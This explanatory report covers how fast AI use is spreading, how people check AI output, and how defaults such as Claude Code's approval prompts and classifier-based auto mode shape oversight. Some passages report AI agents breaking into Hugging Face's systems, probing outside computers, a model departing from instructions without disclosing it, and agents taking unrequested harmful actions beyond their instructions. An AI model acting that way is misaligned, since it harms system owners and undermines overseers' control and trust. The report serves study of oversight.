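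OpenAI's usage data counts anyone who sends at least one message in seven days as a weekly user, so someone who asks for a single soup recipe counts as much as a lawyer who drafts contracts with ChatGPT all week. Competitors mostly publish monthly figures, and it is easier to reach a large number of users over a month than over a week. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing ChatGPT's billion weekly users with the billion monthly users Google reports for its Gemini app.

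People who keep using ChatGPT tend to use it more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task, but OpenAI counted every kind they had ever tried, so that number could not fall.

### Businesses and programmers

The US Census Bureau surveys American employers every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It then changed the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the answers from firms with at least 250 employees. About 12% said yes in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new question by February 2026. Most of that increase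 probably came from the change in wording.

On the new question, the share of all firms using AI rose from 18% between November 2025 and January 2026 (Bonney and colleagues) to 21.7% in July (an analysis of the Census data quoted by Poets&Quants for Undergrads) and 24.6% in the first half of October (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*).

On 19 October, the Census Bureau changed the question again because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next two weeks, 24.2% of firms said yes, but the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from about 27% to 28%. The new name may have confused some respondents, although IBTimes UK notes that the data don't establish this.

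Other surveys give much higher figures for business use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. For the United States the figure was 78%, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of firms paid for an AI product in September, by the payments company Ramp's count. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86% adoption in a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had taken the bank's course for small-business owners.

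| American survey | What counts as using AI | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Census Bureau, October 2026** | The business says it used AI in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| **Ramp, September 2026** | The business paid for an AI product | Over 50% |
| **Executives, winter 2025–26** | An executive says the firm uses AI | 78% |
| **Goldman Sachs, August 2026** | A former course participant says the business uses AI | 86% |

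Much of the difference comes from which businesses each survey covers. Most American firms are tiny, and the Census figure counts a shop with three employees as much as a bank with 30,000. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by number of employees, the figure rose from 18% to 32%. But this is the share of people whose employer uses AI, and many of them may never use it themselves. The Ramp figure leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software.

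Surveys of workers have given conflicting results about the trend. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, published in late 2025, pointed to signs that growth had stalled. In a survey by Bick and colleagues, 12.1% of working-age Americans used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6% did a year later. In another survey, the share of Americans using it at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September.

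Gallup's surveys show growth continuing into 2026. Makridis reports that the share of American employees using AI several times a week rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in the first quarter of 2026. After 2024, most of the increase came from occasional users who began to use it often, not from new users. A survey of only whether people use AI would miss much of this change. However, Bick and colleagues asked about daily use and still found little growth.

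In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for files that give instructions to AI coding agents and for notes crediting an agent with a change. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. An earlier version of the study had put the share at about 16% to 23%. The search misses some use because developers can switch the credits off. Like Microsoft's records of its engineers, the files and notes also don't show whether anyone checked the code.

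### Who can learn from whom

Most ChatGPT users are fairly new to it. It had 300 million weekly users at the end of 2024 and has 1.2 billion now, so someone who copied a current user at random would have at most a one-in-four chance of copying a person with nearly two years of regular use. Some of the other current users had used ChatGPT less often or knew other chatbots, but experienced people to learn from are still scarce while the number of users grows so fast.

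They are probably scarcest where use is growing fastest. OpenAI reports that relative growth since July 2023 has been highest in Africa and Asia and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. Someone in Tashkent who writes to ChatGPT in Uzbek may never hear a warning about invented court cases that circulates among American lawyers.

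Women and men now use ChatGPT about equally. Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Age differences have lasted longer. A 2025 study described by Quartz found that users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from adults who gave their age. OpenAI reported that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in early 2026, though older users were catching up.

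In Gallup's surveys, a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI several times a week, compared with a little over 20% of employees who managed nobody. Juniors in many offices can therefore learn the tools as well as the work from a boss who uses AI more than they do. They may also pick up the boss's way of checking, but only if they see it.

Differences between industries are larger. About 60% of employees in technology and mathematics used AI several times a week, compared with 15% in hospitality, travel and food. Suppose an employee wants to see at least two of her five closest colleagues use it before she starts. If users are scattered at random within each industry, the chance that at least two of the five are users is 91% in technology but only 16% in hospitality. Frequent use also rose with income, from about 19% of people earning under $48,000 to nearly 46% of those earning at least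 $180,000.

Large firms use AI more than small ones, but the smallest firms do not use it least. Willison's figures, averaged over six surveys up to early October 2026, were 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine and 23.3% for those with one to four. In a firm with two employees, each has only one colleague to learn from, so most of their ideas about AI must come from outside. Large firms also use AI more in other rich countries. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports that 20.3% of firms and 52.1% of large firms in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used AI in 2025.

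Even similar firms can differ a great deal in how much their workers use AI. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, workers at 66 large companies got access to Microsoft's Copilot. The average worker used it in 6% of weeks at the company with the lowest use and in 75% at the company with the highest. The company people worked for explained about 26% of the variation in their use, more than five times as much as their industry did. Training and management may account for this, as well as workers copying each other. Whatever the cause, two people with the same job at different firms may see their colleagues set very different examples.

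Some advice can cross these boundaries in writing. The instruction files that Robbes and colleagues searched for often describe how to test a project's code and which conventions to follow. They are meant for AI agents, but a programmer who joins the project can also read them to learn which tests her new colleagues expect. Few office workers have anything like this for letters or price quotations.

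### What surveys reveal about checking

The broadest survey to ask about checking is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

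The 66% could include both someone who once sent an AI-written lunch invitation without reading it and someone who never reads AI output before using it. In the user survey mentioned earlier, *Alignment Debt*, 84.6% of respondents said they cross-checked AI output. The two results are compatible because most people probably check some outputs and not others. If the same people had answered both questions, at least half would have said yes to both. Neither figure measures what share of outputs people check.

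The Melbourne researchers had surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They found that people there had since become less trusting of AI and more worried about it, even as more of them used it. Software developers have moved in the same direction. Each year, the programmers' website Stack Overflow asks its users how much they trust the accuracy of AI output in their work. About 90,000 people took part in 2023, 65,000 in 2024 and 49,000 in 2025.

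| Stack Overflow survey | Use AI tools or plan to | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 70% | 42% | 27% |
| **2024** | 76% | 43% | 31% |
| **2025** | 84% | 33% | 46% |

Developers choose whether to take part, so the respondents differ from year to year. The question is also about their opinion of AI, and developers who are short of time may skip checks even if they distrust it. The figures are therefore consistent with either more checking or less.

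Reports of time spent checking are ambiguous too. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of professionals who work on websites and apps said AI had increased the time they spend reviewing. Fullstory sells software to such people, so the figure deserves some caution. Even if it is right, they may be reviewing less thoroughly. A team that produces three times as many drafts and spends twice as much total time reviewing them gives each draft a third less attention.

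Some studies have observed how people check AI output instead of asking them about it. Robbes and colleagues cite one in which programmers spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions from GitHub's Copilot and 14% writing new code. In another study they cite, developers using the coding tool Cursor accepted 44% of the code it generated. But the tools in both studies are now out of date, and evaluating a suggested line differs from evaluating a whole program written by an agent.

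Anthropic's records of Claude Code cover far more people, but only one company's product, and they don't show how many errors users missed. The Census asks a representative sample the same question about AI use every few weeks, but none of these sources does this for checking. A useful survey of checking would ask people about the last piece of AI output they used at work, what it was for, and what they did to check it first. Researchers could then compare the answers with records of what a smaller group actually did.

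### Decades to adapt, or no time at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their staff around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. They expect this last step to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, courts, hospitals and employers should have time to learn what to check before they hand over their most important work to AI.

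The opposing view is that AI use is already spreading faster than people can develop rules or habits for it. Makridis cites research by Bick and colleagues which found that generative AI spread at least as fast in its first two years as personal computers or the internet had. An office worker can open a chatbot this afternoon, paste in a contract and send the answer to a client without telling her employer.

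Several of the figures on how deeply organisations use AI support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In the Copilot experiment, regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email but no less time in meetings. People need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting, but not to change how they read email.

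An employee can decide alone to check every quotation against the price list, but only the firm can require a second person to approve each contract or give staff time to check. The best evidence for the opposing view concerns these decisions by firms. Makridis reports that the share of employees who strongly agree that their employer has communicated a clear AI strategy rose from 15% in 2024 to 26%. By early 2026, nearly half of employees used AI at least occasionally. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their staff should use it.

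Larger organisations also have gaps in oversight. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) describes a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries. In 40% of their organisations, AI could act without human approval to some or a moderate extent. In 23%, it was unclear who was responsible if an AI system caused harm. But some organisations had kept their old approval procedures while employees worked faster with AI, and this form of slow adaptation may keep checks in place for longer.

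The two sides are partly measuring different things. Use can spread to most workers within a few years while organisations take decades to redesign their work, and the evidence so far suggests that both are happening. Many people could therefore use AI for a long time before their employers decide what to check. How much harm that does depends on what people delegate in the meantime.

To learn whether checking is keeping pace with use, researchers would need more than user counts. They would need to follow the same people and firms for several years, recording which tasks they delegate, how much harm a mistake would do, what share of the outputs they check and how many errors get through. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the records should show firms mostly setting up checks before they delegate dangerous work, and few serious errors getting through even as use grows. If use is outrunning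 adjustment, the records should show firms delegating such work first and adding checks later, often after an accident. Researchers could also measure how long firms take to write a policy after their staff begin to use AI, and whether firms that started in 2026 take less time than those that started in 2023.

### Did the incidents of 2026 make users more careful?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other cases in which their agents had attacked or probed outside computers. In late September, OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TVN24, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, the model too often departed from its instructions and did not always disclose what it was doing.

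AI use kept growing despite the publicity, though it might have grown faster without the incidents. ChatGPT gained its 200 million weekly users in September and October, and the share of American firms using AI rose by about three percentage points between July and October. According to ITHome, OpenAI told reporters in early December that it had over 100 million paying customers, up from about 60 million in February.

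None of this shows whether people checked more. Most ChatGPT users ask questions and don't run agents, so news of a break-in gave them little reason to check what it wrote. Programmers who let agents act without approval were the most likely to react, but Anthropic's figures on auto-approve and Microsoft's records of its engineers both end before July. The Goldman Sachs survey took place in August, after the first disclosures, but a single survey can't show whether more owners had lacked a policy in June.

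Companies that sell agents could measure the effect of the news from records they already hold. They could take people who used an agent regularly in June and compare how often they interrupted it or let it act without approval before and after the news broke. Comparing users in countries where the story got a lot of coverage with those in countries where it got little would help to separate the effect of the news from that of new models released at the same time. There is some reason to expect a small effect, because lawyers went on citing invented cases after Mata v. Avianca made headlines, even though that story was about people doing the same work as them.

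## How much do default settings change what people do?

A default can change what thousands of people do the day it takes effect, without any of them copying a colleague. The change lasts best when keeping the default is less trouble than opting out. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan, for example, saves employees from filling in a form. A coding agent that asks for approval before every command makes more work for its user, and many users have found ways to avoid the prompts.

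### Why people leave a setting alone

Suppose the maker of the office-equipment firm's assistant adds a setting that holds back every quotation until someone has opened the price list, and turns it on for everybody. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons the new employee might leave it on.

Switching off a default setting takes effort. An employee would have to find the setting, and perhaps ask her manager first. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards. It later required a notarised statement, which made opting out much harder.

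She may also take the setting as a recommendation, reasoning that the maker knows the assistant well and presumably turned the setting on because prices need checking. Recommendations carry less weight when people distrust whoever chose the default. She might ignore this one if she thought the maker only wanted to avoid lawsuits.

Finally, the default becomes her reference point, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Turning the setting off feels like giving up a safeguard if it is already on, while turning it on feels like giving up time if it is off. In one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, people found a policy more attractive when researchers had arbitrarily labelled it the status quo.

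Of the three, only the recommendation shows her what someone thinks she should do. That resembles the normative expectation in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, except that the opinion is the maker's, not her colleagues'. She may also guess that most of her colleagues have left the setting on, but she can't tell from that whether they approve of it. If she leaves it on only because she can't find the switch, she has learned nothing about when to check.

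### Arriving sooner or arriving somewhere else

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from American workplace pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. According to a later paper by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new employees fifteen months after the change. Many also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

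Many people eventually join a pension plan even if nobody enrols them. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25% after one month of service to 80% after 20 months. With automatic enrolment, it reached about 100%, though only after 34 months. So by the twentieth month, at most a fifth of the workers were in the plan only because of the default. Most of the others had joined sooner than they would have on their own.

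*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on savings over a longer period. Between 2005 and 2011, nine companies introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. The researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. When they projected from employees' first year and assumed that 85% would accept the yearly increases, as earlier research had found, the policies seemed to raise saving by 2.6% of income. When they took later events into account, the rise was only 0.6% of income.

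One reason was that employees who had not been automatically enrolled caught up by raising their contributions faster. Others changed their default settings. In a larger sample of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Many left their jobs before they had a full right to their employer's contributions, and departing workers cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

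Choi and colleagues warn that nine companies are a small sample. Acceptance of the yearly increases was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues assumed acceptance rates that high, their estimate of the effect of adding yearly increases to automatic enrolment rose from 0.2% of income to 0.9%. The higher estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the default caused all the extra increases.

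The same distinction matters for a default that makes people check AI output. Suppose that 80% of staff check quotations from the first day if the price-list setting is on. Without it, the share grows steadily from nothing to 60% over a year as people learn from mistakes and each other. A study that ended after one month would find a difference of 75 percentage points, and one that ended after a year would find 20. The early difference is still worth having if a wrong quotation in the first month could lose an important customer. But by the end of the year, the default accounts for only 20 of the 80 percentage points, because 60% of staff would have been checking by then without it.

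*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, cites a finding that nudges work only when they steer people towards options they already want. A nudge is any change in how choices are presented that leaves people free to choose, and a default is one kind. If the finding holds for defaults, they should mostly help people do sooner what they already meant to do.

### How large is the effect in general?

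Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in defaults, covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in studies where people chose yes or no. The results varied a great deal. The opt-out default significantly increased uptake in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in 10, and significantly reduced uptake in 2.

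The researchers also had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would have triggered each of the three mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects when the coders thought they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no significant difference, but the coders were guessing at what participants had thought, and few studies made a default hard to leave. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* did find an effect of effort, based on five results. Making an option less convenient changed behaviour by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.14 to 1.19.

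Researchers disagree much more about nudges in general. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures, so the published average is too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data using two combined corrections for this bias. One estimates how much more likely a result is to be published if it is positive or statistically significant. The other checks whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, as they would if small studies with modest results went unpublished.

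The table shows average effects in standard deviations. The last row covers nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

| Studies pooled | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Defaults only** (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| **All nudges** (Maier and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| **Changes to the structure of a choice** (Maier and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.12 |

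The average effect of structural nudges after correction could plausibly be from 0 to 0.43, and the data fit an average of zero about as well as a positive one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the evidence favoured a real effect over none by about three to one.

The estimate for defaults went up because Jachimowicz and colleagues used a different correction, trim-and-fill, which adds studies that seem to be missing, and the missing ones appeared to have large effects. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied trim-and-fill to the data from Mertens and colleagues, and it cut the average to 0.08. The choice of method therefore can't fully explain why defaults look stronger than other nudges. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their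 general doubts, but they cite only the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so their opinion isn't separate evidence.

Some statisticians object to averaging such different studies at all. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected average is close to zero only because the correction methods assume a symmetrical spread of effects. Since 91% of the published results are positive, this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. There might instead be many nudges with tiny positive effects and a few with large ones. Under the assumptions of these methods, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on which method is used.

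Those two figures are less encouraging than they look. If effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half still averages 0.40. An employer choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance which half its effect will fall into, and Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a review of 14 meta-analyses that found no reliable way to predict this.

Government trials avoid much of the publication problem because researchers can obtain the full record. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison in which nudges raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials run by government nudge units. The government trials mostly tested letters and reminders, and none changed a default.

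Defaults probably have a stronger effect than most nudges, but the average of 27 percentage points is a poor forecast for any particular default. The effect may also depend on how quickly people decide. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults had a clear effect when people had little time and almost none when they had longer. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a default to make people think carefully about an AI's output.

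### How often programmers approve what an agent asks

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked by default for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which the company published that August, put the figure at 97%.

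Articles about the agent quote both numbers. Anthropic didn't report in either post how many prompts it counted or over what period, so we can't tell why the numbers differ. If both counts covered the same kinds of prompt, the refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands. If users increasingly exempted routine commands from approval, the refusal rate should have risen, because this removes prompts they would almost always have accepted.

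A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. If 97% of an agent's commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97% of them. To find out whether people were reading the approval prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model used to allow or block actions.

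| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

Programmers might be more careful with their own code, where a deleted file is really gone. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, and they were paid to finish tasks. Anthropic sells the agent and had already decided that users would like fewer interruptions. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and even if people caught three times as many at work, they would still miss more than half.

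### Why prompts wear out

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may be because testers who click without reading get through more prompts, but repetition is still a likely cause. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watched a clock for rare irregularities and became much worse at spotting them within the first half hour. The article also describes a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. Over time, reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines.

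Users also gain very little from reading the prompts. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and it takes ten seconds to read a command properly. A careful user then spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command she finds. The other 999 times, she gets the same result as a colleague who approves every command without reading it. Similarly, in the game between users and developers, people who check a safe product get the same result as people who don't.

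Some prompts also require a judgement that the user can't easily make. The command may be too complicated to follow at a glance, or she may not know who else uses the files it would delete. Rejecting the command stops the work, while approving it nearly always turns out fine.

People therefore try to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Full auto-approve is also more common among experienced users, as Anthropic's earlier study of the agent found.

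An employee who does nothing stays in the pension plan, but a programmer who keeps the approval prompts has to respond to each one. If she gets 60 prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, keeping the default takes five minutes a day, while turning it off takes less than one minute. The wish to avoid effort, which keeps people in pension plans, therefore pushes programmers to turn off approval prompts, even if they think the developer's recommendation is sensible.

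### What developers changed in 2026

Anthropic first offered an alternative, called auto mode, as a preview for Team customers. In auto mode, a classifier checks the riskier actions and the rest go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval.

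On 14 August 2026, auto mode, in which software reviews actions in the user's place, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps at the end of the month. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode.

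Evidence from actual use supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. The AI took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen the mode themselves, so they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Self-selection also weakens Anthropic's finding that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, since the keenest programmers may have adopted it first.

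The classifier also makes mistakes. In a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, an earlier version let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and both posts recommend human review for important systems.

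The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the programmer Simon Willison also objects. He doesn't trust AI-based protection against malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files, because an AI model may not give the same answer every time. He would rather have the operating system limit which files and network connections the agent can use. He also notes that auto mode lets the agent install software that a project already lists as required, so it would not stop an attacker who had tampered with that software.

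### Designs that make people check

Designers can also try to make people think harder about each decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people before chatbots were common. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thought.

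People who dislike a safeguard are likely to turn it off if they can, as many Claude Code users did with the approval prompts. An employer could lock the setting, but employees can still click through a screen or type a hasty first answer to get to the AI's advice.

Asking fewer and better questions may annoy people less. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may reject a plan just because they wanted a different feature, and a plan probably contains more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't measure how much better they are at spotting danger in plans. But so many rejections show that people are reading plans and comparing them with what they want. They also know more about their own aims than about the side effects of a shell command.

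Another possibility is to let the classifier choose which actions people review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. At those rates, it would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. About one in six of these 48 would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 overall, so reviewing them would be worth the effort. Someone who reviewed only the blocked actions would never see the other two dangerous ones. But if she reviewed all 10,000 and caught dangerous actions at the same rate as the testers in the experiment, she would miss eight or nine.

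The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues lasted a single session, so it couldn't show whether people kept thinking for themselves once the design no longer made them. Anthropic's change of default lets researchers study this. Programmers who joined in late July spent a few weeks approving commands by hand before auto mode became the default, while those who joined in late August could start without ever seeing a routine prompt. If the prompts taught the first group a habit of checking, that group should now interrupt the agent more often, or read more of its finished code, than the second. If the groups don't differ, the prompts made people click without teaching them that habit.

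## Can defaults take the place of learned norms?

A default can take the place of a learned norm when software does the checking, but not when it only reminds a person to check. For example, a legal research tool that looks up every citation before displaying it protects a lawyer who doesn't know that AI systems can invent cases, while a reminder to look up citations protects her only if she acts on it.

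### The case for replacing norms

Suppose the maker of the assistant used at the office-equipment firm releases a new version on Monday. If the staff learn from each other how far to trust it, somebody has to test it and the rest have to notice. Another version may arrive before half of them have changed their routine. A new default can reach every customer that day, including people who never discuss AI at work.

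The maker can also know the new version's error rate more precisely than any single user. An employee who checks 50 quotations and finds one error would estimate the error rate at 2%, but the true rate could be from well under 1% to about 10%. A maker that has checked 10,000 quotations and found 200 errors knows the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 2.5%, so the maker could turn a check on for a version that gets 5% of quotations wrong and off for one that gets 1% wrong, without anyone having to unlearn a habit.

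Defaults also protect people who have nobody skilled to copy and so learn norms late or not at all, such as those who represent themselves in court or work in very small firms.

Software doesn't get tired of checking, either. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. If the assistant automatically compared every figure with the price list, the staff could stop checking by hand and the customers would be no worse off.

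### What a setting can't do

Many checks still need a person. People also bypass settings that slow them down, as many Claude Code users did with its approval prompts.

A default setting also works only in the product that has it. *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that began as a government unit, notes that many employees bring their own AI tools to work without permission. Suppose a check in a firm's assistant catches 90% of wrong price quotations, but staff draft a quarter of their quotations in a phone chatbot without the check. The firm then catches only about 68% of the errors. An employee who has learned to compare figures with the price list can do so with any tool.

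Automatic checks can be wrong too, and somebody has to notice when they are. If a supplier raises its prices and nobody updates the price list, the assistant will approve quotations that lose money. An employee who has often worked with the list may notice that a price looks too low, but one who has only seen the assistant's approval probably won't.

The Behavioural Insights Team cites research in which radiology trainees became more accurate with AI and overruled it when it was wrong, but they were learning to read scans themselves. It also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more tended to think less critically about its output, while those more confident in their own skills tended to think more critically. These are self-reports, and they don't show whether the attitudes or the thinking habits came first. Collins and colleagues found that judging an AI's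 answers did more good than restricting access to it, but people can judge answers only if they keep the skill.

The maker may also gain from less checking. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that AI companies' incentives "may skew towards encouraging maximum AI use", though it offers no evidence on how companies choose their settings. Even a small loss could sway a company. Suppose the maker earns 10 cents for each quotation, and customers annoyed by a compulsory check draft 5% fewer. The check then costs the maker half a cent per quotation. If 5% of quotations are wrong, the same check saves the customer an average of 50 cents per quotation, a hundred times the maker's loss. The maker will still want to drop the check unless customers notice the saving and choose its product because of it.

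Fear of lawsuits, however, pushes makers to add approval prompts. A maker that asks the user to approve everything can blame the user when something goes wrong, even if it knows that hardly anyone reads the prompts. The number of prompts therefore doesn't prove whether a maker's intentions are good or bad. Anthropic's switch to auto mode suited its commercial interests, but in the company's own tests auto mode also stopped dangerous commands more often.

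### Can a default start a norm?

A default might start a norm instead of replacing one. If the price-list setting gets most of the staff checking, newcomers may copy them and keep checking after the firm drops the setting.

Checks required by a default can pass on a norm only if colleagues see them and believe that people make them by choice. Suppose a newcomer knows that the assistant won't release a quotation until someone opens the price list. When she sees the list on a colleague's screen, she can tell that he wants to send a quotation, but not whether he believes she ought to compare the figures, as a social norm in Bicchieri's sense requires. A manager would teach the newcomer more by explaining the reason for the setting and checking her own quotations on days when it is off.

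Enough people must also keep checking after the setting is turned off. In the earlier example, checking spreads unaided once 20% of staff do it. In an office of 40, the setting might make 32 people open the price list, of whom 16 actually compare the figures. The habit will keep growing only if more than eight of those 16 continue without the setting. The firm can't count them while the setting is on, but it could first turn the setting off for a few randomly chosen people and see whether they still check.

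People are more likely to keep checking if they have found errors that way. Someone who carefully checks 100 quotations has an 87% chance of finding at least one error if 2% are wrong, but only a 10% chance if 0.1% are wrong. A default is therefore more likely to create a lasting habit when the assistant is mediocre than when it is very good, because most users of a very good assistant would never see a reason for the setting.

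### Do early habits harden?

The Behavioural Insights Team argues that the first habits people form with AI will be hard to change. Casual experiments become habits, and people build their work around them, so even a better way of working becomes harder to adopt. Organisations then design their processes around what people already do. The team concluded in 2025 that the following 6 to 18 months would be decisive, a period that ends no later than mid-2027.

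It is a conjecture that people who start out careless about checking AI stay careless. The Behavioural Insights Team cites Microsoft's 2024 survey, in which 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI and 46% of those users had started within the previous six months. These figures show how quickly people took up AI, but not whether their early checking habits persist.

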